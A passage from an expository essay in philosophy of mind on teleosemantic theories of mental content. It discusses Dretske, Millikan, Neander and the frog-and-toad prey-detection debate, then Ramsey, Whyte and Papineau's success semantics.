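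Dretske replies that some animals can keep learning new signs of the same thing. The rat might learn to recognise rattlesnakes by smell, and later in some other way. Only a limited list of stimuli can trigger S at any one time, but the list may keep growing, so no fixed list gives the content that S has throughout the rat's life. The snake stays the same as the list changes, so Dretske concludes that S represents the snake, and that an animal with this open-ended ability to learn can have states with definite distal contents.

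Loewer's *From Information to Intentionality* was an early criticism of Dretske's approach, and philosophers still dispute whether the ability to learn new signs solves the problem. One weakness of this solution is that it assumes the content of S stays the same while its triggers change. If S meant *image or sound* in spring, it may mean *image, sound or smell* by summer.

Garson agrees that Dretske was wrong to speak of a content that stays the same over time. He proposes instead that the rat has a mechanism whose function is to produce S in response to whatever stimuli the rat has come to associate with it. That function specifies no particular list of stimuli, so no list belongs in the content of S at any time. This excludes the lists but seems to leave another candidate, *a stimulus that the rat has learned to treat as a sign*, which describes stimuli and not snakes. Dretske could say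 that the rat learned the smell as a sign of snakes. But its brain could make the connection only because the smell came with an image, a sound or a bite, all of which reach the brain through the senses.

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, proposes a different solution for perception. As Garson describes it, Schulte appeals to constancy mechanisms, such as the one that makes a tennis ball look the same size as it rolls away, although its retinal image shrinks. Many different retinal images produce the same perceptual state, and Schulte identifies the state's content with its least disjunctive normal cause, the ball's actual size. Garson objects that the preference for less disjunctive causes is ad hoc. Neander offers another answer, which depends on which links in the causal chain carry information about which others.

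Even if Dretske is right about animals that learn new signs, much of perception appears to be innate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, by 1988 he seems to have dropped the learning requirement for content in general but kept it for content that explains behaviour. This change allows innate perceptual states to have content, but leaves him unable to explain why that content is distal.

### Whether content causes anything

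When the bird sees a pellet, C occurs, and signals travel from its brain to the muscles of its neck. A physiologist could explain each contraction without mentioning pellets. If the pattern of firing is enough to move the muscles, it isn't clear what content contributes to the movement. *It Is What You Think* quotes Dretske's comparison with a brick that breaks a window. The brick came from Hoboken, but its origin has nothing to do with why the window broke, and the content of a belief might be just as irrelevant to what the belief causes. O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, uses the term "content causation problem" for the task of explaining how content can affect behaviour.

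Dretske's answer depends on a distinction between triggering and structuring causes, which he illustrates in a later paper, *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, with a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they explain why moving the mouse moves the cursor. In Ludwig's house, a fall in temperature below 68 degrees Fahrenheit triggers the heater. The fall turns on the heater and not the washing machine because someone wired the thermostat that way.

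Dretske holds that explanations by beliefs and desires give the structuring causes of behaviour. For him, behaviour is the process in which an inner state causes a bodily movement, not the movement itself. Ludwig notes that his arm can rise without his raising it, and only his raising it calls for an explanation in terms of his reasons. So physiology explains why the bird's head moves when C occurs, while the content of C is supposed to explain why C causes pecking rather than, say, flight. The two explanations do not compete, because they explain different things.

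This ingenious account keeps both explanations, but it may answer the wrong question. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a common complaint that Dretske explains only why one type of state causes one type of movement. His critics wanted to know how content matters each time a particular state causes a particular movement. Ludwig adds that someone who asks why you opened the window isn't asking how you learned to open windows. He thinks we would still explain a person's actions by their reasons even if we were convinced the person had existed for only five minutes.

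Ludwig's more damaging objection is that C's content came too late to explain why C was connected to pecking. C already indicated pellets before the bird learned anything, and this is why the reward made the connection. But C had no function of indicating pellets, and so no content, until the connection existed. The connection is therefore due to past indication, which is not the same as content. If Dretske tried to repair the theory by saying that C represents whatever it used to indicate, the theory would imply that almost everything that has existed for any length of time represents something.

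Dretske replied that content can still be relevant to an explanation because it points to the real structuring cause. Ludwig finds this implausible, and asks why we should mention content if we could mention past indication instead. But explanations of this kind are familiar. Someone who says that a road is straight because it is Roman tells us something useful, even though "Roman" only means that the Romans built it, and their way of building made it straight. Dretske's reply seems good enough to show that talk of content can be informative, but it does not show that content causes anything.

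Ludwig also objects that the same belief can lead to very different behaviour. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, insult you back or start planning your downfall, depending on what else I believe and want. Similarly, if the bird later starts carrying pellets to its nest, the fact that pecking once brought it food doesn't explain why. Maya's belief is even harder for Dretske to explain, because she has never been rewarded for acting on a belief about this particular curry. He might say that learning recruits a state for a flexible role, so that its effects depend on which other states are present. But in his model, reward strengthens a link between a state and a movement. Ludwig doubts that reward could also fit a state for a role that depends on its own content and on the contents of many other states.

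Some philosophers defend the causal relevance of the mind with interventionist accounts of causation, on which one factor is causally relevant to another if changing the first would change the second while suitable other factors stay fixed. *Mental causation by causal modelling* illustrates a similar idea with two assassins. Apprentice shoots Victim, but if Apprentice had not fired, Expert would have, and Victim would have died anyway. Apprentice's shot still caused the death, because if we hold fixed that Expert did not fire, Victim would have survived without it.

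The interventionist test gives a mixed result for the bird. If C had indicated pebbles during training, it would not now cause pecking, so past indication passes the test as a cause of the connection between C and pecking. But if we change only the bird's history and hold its present brain fixed, it pecks exactly as before, so the content of C fails the test as a cause of the present peck.

An interventionist might object that we shouldn't hold the brain fixed when we test a mental property. The objection is reasonable if the property depends entirely on the present state of the brain, because we couldn't change the property without changing the brain. Ludwig compares reasons to a desk's solidity, which explains why a computer on the desk doesn't fall through. The forces between molecules explain this too, but the two explanations don't compete, because the molecular structure makes the desk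 solid.

Dretske can't use this defence, however. On his theory, two birds with identical brains could have states with different contents if they had learned in different surroundings. So the content could in principle change while the brain stayed the same, without affecting how the muscles move. Anyone who accepts Putnam's conclusion about the two Oscars faces the same difficulty, whether or not they agree with Dretske about learning.

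### Why learning and not evolution?

Imagine a second bird that hatches with C already connected to pecking, because its ancestors lived on red pellets. Dretske denies that the content of C explains this bird's behaviour, since the bird didn't learn to peck. Dennett (1991) challenges this distinction in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*. As Butlin puts the challenge, it isn't clear why learning must establish the relationship between the environment, the inner state and the behaviour, when evolution or design could do so too.

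Dretske's reason is that selection explains why there are birds like this one, but not why this bird's C makes it peck. The bird's genes and development explain why C has that effect. Cummins made a similar argument about hearts, and Millikan's reply to him seems to work here too. If pecking at red things had not fed the bird's ancestors, this bird would probably not have hatched with those genes.

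Butlin also considers the argument that learning must be required because thermostats and plants would otherwise count as agents. The flowers of the scarlet gilia, one of Dretske's examples, change colour at the height of summer. The plant must have some internal state that correlates with the season and causes the change, but it would be odd to say that thought governs the colour. Butlin finds this argument too simple, and suggests adding that an agent should be partly independent of the information that went into its initial form. He allows that a full justification would need more. He also argues that learning is not enough for agency, since a trained image classifier would meet Dretske's conditions without pursuing any goal.

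These are reasons to think that learning matters to whether a creature is an agent, but they do not show that it matters to whether the creature represents anything. If both birds peck at a red bead, it is hard to see why only the one that learned to peck has made a mistake.

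## Content fixed by use or by selected sensitivity: Millikan, Neander and the frog

Millikan and Neander both think evolution can give a state content as well as learning can, so it doesn't matter much to them whether a bird learned to peck at red pellets or hatched with the habit. They disagree about what the content is. Small, round, red things typically cause the bird's visual state, and the state's use is to get the bird fed. Millikan puts more weight on the use, so on her theory the state means roughly that there is food ahead. Neander emphasizes what the visual system evolved to respond to, so on her theory the state means that there is something small, round and red ahead. A bird that pecks at a red bead has therefore made a mistake on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's. Philosophers have mostly argued about this using frogs and toads, because biologists know a good deal about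 how these animals catch their prey.

### Producers, consumers and mapping rules

Millikan holds that every representation passes from a producer, which makes it, to one or more consumers, which respond to it. Selection or learning must have shaped the producer and consumers to work together. In a simple animal, the producer might be a sensory system and the consumer a motor system. The theory also covers signals between animals, which are easier to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses one of Millikan's favourite examples, in which a beaver (the producer) slaps its tail on the water and nearby beavers (the consumers) dive for cover.

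To find out what a splash means, we first ask what diving is for, which is to escape danger. We then look at the past occasions that explain why beavers still dive when they hear a splash, and ask what the splashes corresponded to on those occasions. When there was danger about, the beavers that dived escaped it. When there was none, they only wasted energy. So the correspondence that explains the success of diving is

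splash at place *l* and time *t* → danger at place *l* and time *t*.

Millikan calls this a mapping rule. The place and time of the splash are part of the signal, so a splash an hour later means danger an hour later. A single splash has its content because it belongs to a set of possible signals that one rule covers.

The honeybee's waggle dance has a richer rule. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the length and direction of one part of the dance, the waggle run, affect how far and in what direction other bees fly. Their flights reach nectar only if

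dance at place *l* and time *t*, with a waggle run of a given length and direction → nectar at time *t*, at distance *d* and in direction *r* from *l*.

Each length of run goes with a distance, and each direction of run with a direction of flight. If a dance sends bees to an empty field, the rule still assigns nectar at that spot to the dance, and the dance is false. (Millikan thinks that some signals direct behaviour as well as describing the world, but only the descriptive side matters here.)

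Millikan uses "Normal", with a capital letter, to describe the way consumers did their job on the occasions that mattered for selection. This need not be what usually happens. Most splashes could be false alarms, as long as the true ones saved enough beavers. Her theory therefore doesn't need Dretske's requirement of certainty, which caused the problem with monarchs and viceroys.

The theory also has an answer to the distality problem. A pattern of light on the retina never fed a frog, so it isn't what the frog's feeding system needed. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, points out, however, that the light helps explain the frog's success, since without it the frog would not have entered the relevant state. On Millikan's behalf, he takes the state as given and asks what else had to be true for the consumer to succeed. The frog also needed oxygen and gravity, but it needed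 them whatever signal its eyes produced. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, excludes such conditions by requiring each signal in a set to have its own distinct condition.

### Neander's response functions

Neander's theory is narrower, covering only the states that sensory systems produce and leaving concepts and beliefs for later. Its main idea is that a system can have the function of responding to one thing by doing another. In a review of Neander's 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental*, published under the same title, Martínez gives the example of melatonin, a hormone that makes many animals sleepy. Producing it when the light dims is more useful than producing it at random or at dawn, so selection can favour producing it in response to dimming. Neander needs this idea because selected functions are effects, but she thinks a sensory state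 gets its content from its causes.

Put in terms of selection, her theory is that a sensory state R, produced by a system S, means that C is present, and not that some more proximal item Q is present, if:

1. selection favoured S for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured S for producing R in response to Q, it did so because responding to Q was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

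Suppose C is a small dark thing moving past a frog and Q is the light that travels from it to the frog's eye. As Dretske saw, selection favoured responding to both. But the frog responds to the thing *by* responding to the light, not the other way round, so the second clause excludes the light. Unlike Dretske's solution, this one also works for innate perception.

### From the eye to the tongue

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959) begins with how frogs hunt. A frog will starve to death surrounded by food that isn't moving, and it will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. To find out what the eye contributes, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve and from where those fibres end in the tectum, the main visual area of a frog's brain. The frog faced the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across.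 The experimenters used magnets on the outside to move discs, squares and other objects over the inner surface.

They found four main kinds of fibre. One kind responds to sharp edges, whether moving or still, another to moving edges, and a third to dimming. The fourth kind, which they called convexity detectors, responds to small dark objects with curved edges or corners. In a typical test, a fibre of this kind with a receptive field of about 7 degrees did not respond to a dark square 8 degrees wide that entered edge first, but responded well if a corner came first. Changes in the general lighting had little effect. The fibre did not respond when the experimenters waved a large colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog, or when they fixed a fly-sized object to the photograph and moved the two together. It fired strongly when they moved the object across the photograph. They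 admitted being tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

Later research found no type of retinal cell that responds only to prey. The neuroethologist Jörg-Peter Ewert found that a toad's brain picks out prey by combining signals from several types of retinal cell. He moved pieces of black cardboard in front of toads and counted how often they tried to catch them. Within limits, making a strip longer in the direction of its movement made it more attractive, as if it were a crawling worm. When he turned the strip so that its long side lay across the direction of movement, the toads largely ignored it.

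T5.2 cells in the toad's tectum show a similar preference. They receive input that originates in the retina, and a neighbouring area, the pretectum, inhibits their response to shapes that are not worm-like. Their signals go on to the hindbrain, where other circuits organise turning, approaching and snapping. *Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads* reports that the cells fire before a toad turns or snaps at prey, and that this firing depends on the toad's motivation and attention. The cells are typically active while the toad turns but silent while it snaps. After damage to the pretectum, both the cells and the toad lose their preference for worm-like shapes.

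So there is good evidence for a vehicle, an inner state that comes between seeing the prey and catching it. The recordings show what triggers this state and what it helps cause, but not whether it means *food*, *prey* or *something that moves like a worm*.

### Two answers, and two kinds of mistake

An appeal to selected function doesn't settle the matter by itself. Fodor supposes, unrealistically, that in a frog's surroundings all flies are small, dark moving things and all small, dark moving things are flies. Snapping at flies would then have been exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark moving things, so we could describe the function of the frog's detector either way. This is one form of functional indeterminacy.

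Another form arises even if things sometimes have one of the two properties without the other, because, as Millikan noted, a trait usually has a series of functions. Neander imagines antelopes in which selection favoured a new shape of haemoglobin. It took up more oxygen, which let the antelopes move to higher ground, where better summer pasture made them healthier and more likely to reproduce. Similarly, a frog's detector responded to small, dark moving things, which helped the frog to catch them, and catching them fed the frog. Neander calls the contents near the start of such a series "low" and those near the end "high".

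The two theories single out different contents from among these. The frog's feeding system has the function of providing food, and in the past it did so when the visual state corresponded to food. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore means that there is frog food at a certain place and time, not that there is a fly, since flies mattered only because frogs could live on them. Neander replies that the frog's eye isn't causally sensitive to nutrition, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. On her theory, the state means that there is something small, dark and moving. For toads, the content would be closer to *something elongated and moving lengthwise*.

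The two theories often disagree about when an animal is in error. The cases below draw partly on Neander's *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist* and assume that each stimulus triggers the toad's prey-catching state.

| What sets off the state | If it means "food" | If it means "something worm-like" |
|---|---|---|
| A worm crawling past | True | True |
| A cardboard strip moving lengthwise | False | True |
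| A stunned cricket moving sideways past a brain-damaged toad | True | False |
| An experimenter's hand near a brain-damaged toad | False | False |

The last two rows show that a frog can misrepresent things even if its state means only *small, dark and moving*, which some philosophers had assumed was impossible. Still, a healthy frog in ordinary surroundings would rarely be mistaken on Neander's theory, whereas on Millikan's it would be mistaken every time it struck at something inedible.

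Suppose that a frog strikes at 100 small, dark moving things, and 80 of them are food. If the frog's state has the low content *small, dark and moving*, it is true 100 times, and each true state brings 0.8 of a meal on average. If it has the high content *food*, it is true 80 times, and each true state brings a whole meal. According to Bergman, Martínez described the choice in 2013 as one between low content, which makes the state true more often, and high content, which makes its truth worth more to the animal. We don't seem to be able to work out from either number which content is the right one.

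Neander argues that it would be strange to say that a frog is mistaken when its visual system is working as it evolved to work. People do make mistakes without any malfunction, but she thinks this is because they learn and draw inferences, and a sound method of inference can lead to a false conclusion. The argument isn't decisive. A bee's dance may correctly direct other bees to a patch of flowers that other insects have emptied since the bee visited it. It seems natural to call the dance false, though nothing has gone wrong in the bee. Neander could answer that a dance is not a sensory state, but it isn't obvious why sensory states should be different.

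She has a better argument from the science of vision. Mainstream theories hold that a visual system represents surface features, such as shape and movement, before it represents anything deeper, such as whether something is edible. Millikan's theory implies that some animals represent only the deeper property. Schulte's *How Frogs See the World* (2012) also proposes an empirical test in place of intuitions about frogs and, like her, concludes that Millikan's theory gives the wrong contents for this kind of explanation. But the scientists' descriptions are mixed. As Martínez points out, Lettvin and his colleagues presented the fibres they studied as a system for detecting bugs. Ewert explains how toad cells respond to shape and movement, but calls the resulting category "prey".

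### Infected flies and the kimu

A fly is no use to a frog if it carries a deadly infection, or if a crow is waiting nearby to eat the frog. When flies helped the frog's ancestors survive, neither was the case. Neander objects that, on Millikan's theory, the frog's state must therefore mean *uninfected food with no crow about*, and so on with no clear end. Bergman quotes her example of a male hoverfly chasing a female. The chase contributes to the next generation only if the female is fertile and lives long enough to lay eggs. It seems absurd to say that the male misrepresents her if a bat is about to eat her.

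Millikan replies that the producer of a representation must also be able to perform its function. A frog's visual system can have the function of producing states that correspond to uninfected food only if it is sensitive to signs that the food is uninfected, and there are no such signs. Martínez disputes this, and there is reason to side with him. The frog can't see nutrition either. It relies on a rough correlation between being a small, dark moving thing and being nutritious. Such things are also often nutritious, uninfected and not near a crow. If a rough correlation is enough for the content *food*, it is hard to see why it isn't enough for *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. If Millikan requires more than a correlation, her theory may be unable to assign the content *food* as well.

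Artiga adds that Millikan can't exclude the extra conditions by asking for the least detailed explanation of the consumer's success. Such an explanation can omit gravity, but whether the prey was poisonous made a specific difference to whether eating it helped, just as its being nutritious did. Someone might reply that the absence of poison only means that nothing interfered. Artiga allows that such distinctions could remove some candidates, but he doubts that they would leave only one.

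Paul Pietroski's 1992 objection uses an imaginary species, the kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the rising sun or at red flowers. Selection favours the mutation only because the climbers escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valleys at dawn. On Millikan's theory, B means that the place is free of snorf, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. If someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

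Millikan accepts the result. She says that a state need not be caused by the property it represents. Otherwise, she asks, how could a tortoise think of something as food, when being nutritious is invisible? Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But people climb hills for the view, so wanting to see red may be reason enough. It is also doubtful that the contents cognitive scientists ascribe have to make behaviour look reasonable.

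Millikan can count the response to the red flag as a mistake, as she does when frogs snap at pellets, so the flag doesn't refute her theory. The kimu's desire is harder for her to explain. Pietroski describes the kimu as liking to look at red things, which predicts what they do with flags and flowers as well as hills. A desire to avoid snorf would predict none of this unless the kimu also had false beliefs about where the snorf were. Neander's theory, by contrast, implies that B means *red*. *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* concludes from Neander's and Pietroski's objections that Millikan's theory is inadequate by itself, but still bases an account of animal signals on it.

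The usual description of Millikan as concerned only with consumers may be unfair, however. She rejects it, and in her later work she gives producers a larger role, holding that representations produced in the Normal way carry natural information about what they represent. It is unclear whether this claim adds to her original theory or was already part of it.

### Contents that don't cause anything

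Neander excludes *food* as the content of the frog's visual state because the food's being nutritious doesn't trigger that state. Requiring content to play this causal role also excludes some contents we would want to keep. Millikan points out that no tomorrow has ever caused a thought about tomorrow. This isn't a counterexample to Neander's theory, which isn't about thoughts, but it does show that the theory would need substantial additions to cover beliefs.

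Todd Ganson's 2021 objection is more serious because it concerns perception itself. Visual systems estimate distance partly from cues that correlate with distance but are not effects of it. Suppose regions with convex outlines tend to be nearer than the regions beside them. An animal could use convexity to judge what is near, although being near doesn't make an outline convex. If distance plays no part in causing the resulting state, then by Neander's first clause the state can't represent distance. E. J. Green raised a related problem about movement in 2017. Seeing something move from one place to another seems different from seeing something at the first place and then something at the second, but he argues that Neander's causal requirement allows only the second kind of content. If he is right, Neander may not be able to include "moving" in her account of what the frog sees.

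A natural repair is to say that selection favoured the system for producing states that correlate with a condition, whether or not the condition causes them. This would allow states to represent distance. But small, dark moving things also correlate with food, so the repair seems to allow *food* as a content again, which would bring back the indeterminacy that the causal requirement removed. A defender could accept several contents and say that each is useful for a different kind of explanation, but would then have to give up Neander's claim to have identified the state's one content.

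The causal requirement may also fail to settle what the frog's state represents. Flies cause that state, so Neander has to say that they cause it in virtue of being small, dark and moving, and not in virtue of being flies. Martínez objects that causal claims of this kind depend on context, and that in some contexts it is proper to say that a toad responds to bugs by responding to how they look. If selection favoured responding to bugs in this way, Neander's second clause favours the content *bug*, because the look of a bug is then only a means. Neander insists that the second clause applies only to contents that have already passed the first. This makes her theory consistent, but it then depends heavily on the phrase "in virtue of".

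Martínez also objects on information-theoretic grounds. If a bug affects the toad's cells only by affecting the light, then by the data-processing inequality the cells carry at least as much information about the light as about the bug. This would be a strong objection to a theory on which a state means whatever it carries most information about. But Neander's second clause depends on which response is a means to which, so the inequality does not directly count against it. It matters only if she also relies, as Martínez thinks she sometimes does, on which stimuli the cells respond to differently.

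Neander adds a principle to deal with values that the system never met while it was evolving. A set of inner states can have the function of mirroring a range of outer conditions, with similar states standing for similar conditions. A state that never occurred in an ancestor could then get its content from its place in the range. Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, object that this place may not be definite enough. They imagine a system with five states for acceleration. Selection has fixed that S1 means zero, S2 means up to 1 metre per second squared, and S5 means more than 5, but S3 and S4 never occurred. The boundary between S3 and S4 could be at 2 or at 4, and the system's history does not determine which, because Neander allows the inner states to be spaced unevenly.

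They also doubt that her theory can allow for a state that misrepresents things every time it occurs. For example, colour experience may represent simple colours that objects don't have, although the way surfaces reflect light reliably causes it. Neander's theory implies that the experience represents those ways of reflecting light. They expect her to deny that such constant error is possible, and someone who doubts their account of colour will not see this as a problem for her theory.

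### If nothing settles what the frog represents

Other philosophers have proposed contents between the high and the low. Nicholas Agar proposed in 1993 that the frog represents small, dark, moving food, a content that includes every property that explains why its detector was selected. Artiga objects that this removes the indeterminacy but makes the content implausible, because it would also have to include being free of poison and improving fitness, which explain the selection too. Martínez proposed in 2013 that the state represents the natural kind that explains why these properties occur together. Flies are small, dark, mobile and nutritious because they are flies, so the content is roughly *there is a fly*.

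This explains well why biologists speak of bug detectors, but many animals hunt several kinds of prey. Artiga, who combines Martínez's idea with Millikan's theory and extends it to contents that aren't natural kinds, discusses dragonflies, which have neurons that fire only when a small target moves across the right part of the visual field in the right direction. The neurons then send the dragonfly after the target, which it catches about 95 per cent of the time. If dragonflies eat only mosquitoes, it is easy to say that the neurons represent a mosquito, but Artiga acknowledges that this assumption is a simplification.

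Papineau once thought there was no definite answer for animals without beliefs and desires. In 2016 he changed his mind and offered an account in terms of producers and consumers. He illustrates it with vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because each response helps the monkey survive when that predator is present. To avoid over-specific contents, he counts only the function that a consumer performs by itself, and says the function of the frog's consumer is to catch flying insects. Bergman asks why its function isn't to catch only flying insects that aren't poisonous, since the frog has no other system for avoiding the poisonous ones.

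Bergman thinks the frog's state is indeterminate between the low and high contents, much as it is indeterminate exactly how few hairs make a man bald. The state still excludes plenty of contents, just as "bald" still means something despite being vague. He also argues that the long disagreement is evidence for his view. Philosophers can't agree even about which answer a good theory should give, and the best explanation may be that no answer is right. This is suggestive, though philosophers also disagree about questions that surely have answers. Artiga objects that many unconscious states in the human brain might turn out to be indeterminate in the same way, whereas he takes our best theories in cognitive science to give them definite contents.

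For the reduction of belief, it matters more whether the problem also arises for human beliefs. Bergman argues that it need not, because human beliefs take part in inference, and even a simple version of teleosemantics gives determinate contents to states that do. Maya's case suggests why this could be right. She can believe that there is something brown in a plastic box in her fridge and still wonder whether it is curry. She can discover that it is gravy and lose interest, or believe that there is curry because her flatmate said so, without having seen anything brown. Her belief about how the thing looks and her belief about what it is are different states with different causes and uses. The frog has a single state in place of these two, so nothing it does could show that the state represents one and not the other.

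Inference alone can't fix content, though. If Maya's inner states were connected only to one another, they would have nothing more than labels, as Papineau objected to functionalism. Some of those states must also be linked to curry in the right way, and those links raise the same questions about causes and uses as the frog's. People, apparently unlike frogs, have many separate states whose links can differ, so a theory could use one state to tell what another is about.

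## Desire first: truth as what makes action succeed

In 1927 the philosopher Frank Ramsey discussed a chicken that has learned not to eat a certain kind of caterpillar. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, quotes Ramsey's suggestion that the chicken's behaviour is useful if, and only if, the caterpillars are poisonous. We can therefore say that the chicken believes they are poisonous, and that its belief is true if its behaviour is useful. On this view, the content of the chicken's state depends on when acting on it is useful, not on what caused it.

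The chicken and the frog each have a single response, but what Maya does about the curry depends on what she wants. In 1990 J. T. Whyte extended Ramsey's idea to beliefs that combine with desires. On Whyte's principle, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action the belief and any given desire cause together will fulfil that desire. Maya's belief is about curry in the fridge because curry being in the fridge is the condition under which the actions it causes will get her what she wants. Philosophers call this view success semantics. Ramsey excluded beliefs that people express in words, but Whyte applied his principle to every belief.

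### Why success needs truth

Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, brings out the connection between truth and success by comparing two explanations. Suppose that tonight the curry is still in the fridge. We can explain what Maya does:

- Maya wants to eat curry.
- She believes that going to the fridge will get her curry.
- So she goes to the fridge.

We can also explain why she gets what she wants:

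- Maya wants to eat curry.
- She believes, of something she can do, that it will get her curry.
- This belief is true.
- So she gets curry.

We can explain what Maya does without mentioning truth, which is why functionalists could treat contents as mere labels. But to explain why she succeeds, we need to know what result would satisfy her desire, how the world must be for her action to bring about that result, and whether the world is that way.

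Papineau thinks that explaining Maya's success without mentioning truth would hide a general pattern, although he allows that it may be possible. Such an explanation would say only that she went to the fridge and that going to the fridge gets people curry. But a fisherman who believes there are lobsters in a bay, and puts his traps there, also catches lobsters if his belief is true. His success and Maya's have the same explanation, although they want different things and act differently to get them.

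The pattern also helps explain why internal pathways alone don't determine content. Papineau imagines two physically identical men, Bill and Ben, who each think "Running around will make me warm" and start to run. Bill gets what he wants only if Bill becomes warm, and Ben only if Ben does. Their actions succeed under different conditions, so their beliefs have different truth conditions, even though the same internal causes move their legs.

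### One equation with two unknowns

Whyte's principle explains truth in terms of the satisfaction of desires, which needs explaining just as much. The obvious way to explain satisfaction relies on truth in turn, by defining a desire's satisfaction condition as the result that actions based on the desire will bring about if the beliefs behind them are true. Papineau compares this to trying to solve one equation with two unknowns. Both definitions only restate the principle that actions based on true beliefs satisfy the desires behind them.

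An example shows how little this principle settles. Suppose Maya's desire and belief both contain a mental symbol, C, which we would ordinarily take to refer to curry. Another symbol, S, ordinarily refers to soup. Suppose instead that C refers to soup and S to curry in everything she believes and wants.

| | If C refers to curry | If C refers to soup |
|---|---|---|
| Her desire's satisfaction condition | She gets curry | She gets soup |
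| Her belief's truth condition | Going to the fridge will get her curry | Going to the fridge will get her soup |
| Does acting on the belief, if it is true, satisfy the desire? | Yes | Yes |

If the fridge contains curry and no soup, then on the ordinary reading Maya had a true belief and got what she wanted, while on the swapped reading she had a false belief and is eating something she didn't want. The swapped reading is absurd, but it is consistent with the principle, which covers only cases where beliefs are true. To exclude the swapped reading, we need some independent fact about what Maya wants.

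### Starting with what the desire is for

Papineau argues in *Is Representation Rife?* that an account of content based on function has to start with desires, because functions are effects and beliefs have no characteristic effects of their own. The belief that there is curry in the fridge might send Maya to the kitchen tonight but keep her out of it when she is on a diet. A desire for ice cream, by contrast, has the function of getting its owner to eat ice cream. On his account, selection fixes what desires are for, and a belief's truth condition is then the condition under which the actions it prompts will satisfy the desires it combines with.

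On this account, if learning has kept Maya's desire because desires of that type led to her eating curry, then its satisfaction condition is that she eats curry. Together with her belief, the desire leads her to go to the fridge, and the trip will satisfy it if there is curry there. On another evening she wants to give a hungry friend some curry, and the same belief leads her to tell the friend to look in the fridge. That will also work if there is curry there. It isn't enough that the fridge contains food, which might be cheese, or something brown in a plastic box, which might be gravy. Nor is it enough that there is curry somewhere in the flat, or that light of a certain pattern reaches Maya's retina. Both actions succeed if there is curry in the fridge, so that is what she believes. When her flatmate has finished the curry, this condition doesn't hold, so her belief is false and her trip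 fails.

This reasoning doesn't depend on what usually causes the belief. Papineau considers someone so forgetful that their belief that there is ice cream in the fridge is typically caused by what used to be there. If they go to the fridge when they want ice cream, they still believe that there is ice cream in it now. The theory avoids the disjunction problem because it doesn't require separating the good causes of a belief from the misleading ones.

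In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) describe Millie, who says truly that she wants to drink milk but isn't disposed to drink the only milk in the refrigerator, which is spoiled. Since people are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires, Grant and Phillips-Brown conclude that not just any milk would satisfy her desire. Similarly, mouldy curry probably wouldn't satisfy Maya. This doesn't refute Papineau's account, but it means that "she wants to eat curry" may not state her desire's whole satisfaction condition. If so, her success also depends on the curry being fresh, which she presumably believes it is.

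In 1991 Whyte tried to break the circle without appealing to a history of selection. He proposed that the object of a basic desire is the result that both ends the desire and reinforces the behaviour that led to it. A blow to the stomach might end Maya's craving, but it wouldn't make her more likely to repeat what led to the blow. Eating curry ends the craving and reinforces what she did to get the curry, so this proposal also excludes the swapped reading.

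Papineau objects that eating salted peanuts makes people want more of them, while people often stop wanting grapes they can't reach. Whyte's reinforcement condition deals with the grapes, since failing to reach them reinforces nothing, but the peanuts remain a problem. Papineau also says that years of buying chocolate at the corner shop have not made him want to visit the shop for its own sake. That seems irrelevant, because reinforcement requires only that he be more likely to go there when he next wants chocolate. But he could object instead that if someone already knew the shop sold chocolate, buying it there may not make them any more likely to go there the next time they want some.

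Whyte saw that his proposal needed more work. If someone slips cherries into a woman's handbag without her noticing, she has the cherries she wanted, but her desire may not go away. If she can't tell imitation cherries from real ones, the imitations may extinguish her desire for real ones and reinforce her buying them. Whyte answered that we should ask what would extinguish and reinforce the desire however much her perception improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that we can't say what counts as an improvement without assuming what the woman wants. Hattiangadi seems right that this makes the account circular again, since an ability to tell cherries apart by their subatomic particles is surely irrelevant. An account based on selection handles the handbag case better, because a desire can have fulfilled its function without its owner knowing.

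### When true beliefs are not enough

Maya's trip succeeds only if several of her beliefs are true, including her belief that the fridge is in the kitchen. We can't simply add "provided that her other beliefs are true", because truth is what we are trying to explain. Papineau instead fixes the truth conditions of all her beliefs together, as one solves simultaneous equations. Her belief about the curry combines with one set of beliefs when she fetches a meal and with another when she directs her friend to the fridge. Its truth condition is the one that, together with those of the other beliefs, makes all these actions succeed.

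Maya also has to reason well. Papineau makes the disputed claim that actions ultimately rest on a belief about means, and he holds that people infer this belief from others. If Maya draws the wrong conclusion from true beliefs, their truth won't help her. The principle should therefore cover only actions that follow validly from a belief. But philosophers usually define a valid inference as one that preserves truth, so using validity to explain truth would be circular. Papineau avoids this second circle by giving reasoning a selected function too, which is to produce beliefs that will serve their purpose if the beliefs they are inferred from serve theirs. He notes that theories like Whyte's can't use this solution. If he is right, selection has to explain what reasoning is for as well as what desires are for.

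Another difficulty is that an action can fail even when all the beliefs behind it are true. In 1994 Robert Brandom pointed out that people are ignorant of many things that could stop them. Nanay gives the example of someone who rightly believes there are cookies in the cupboard but doesn't know the cupboard is locked. Devitt (1991), in *Naturalistic Representation*, had already objected that satisfying many desires depends on things outside a person's control, such as other people's whims, however many true beliefs the person has.

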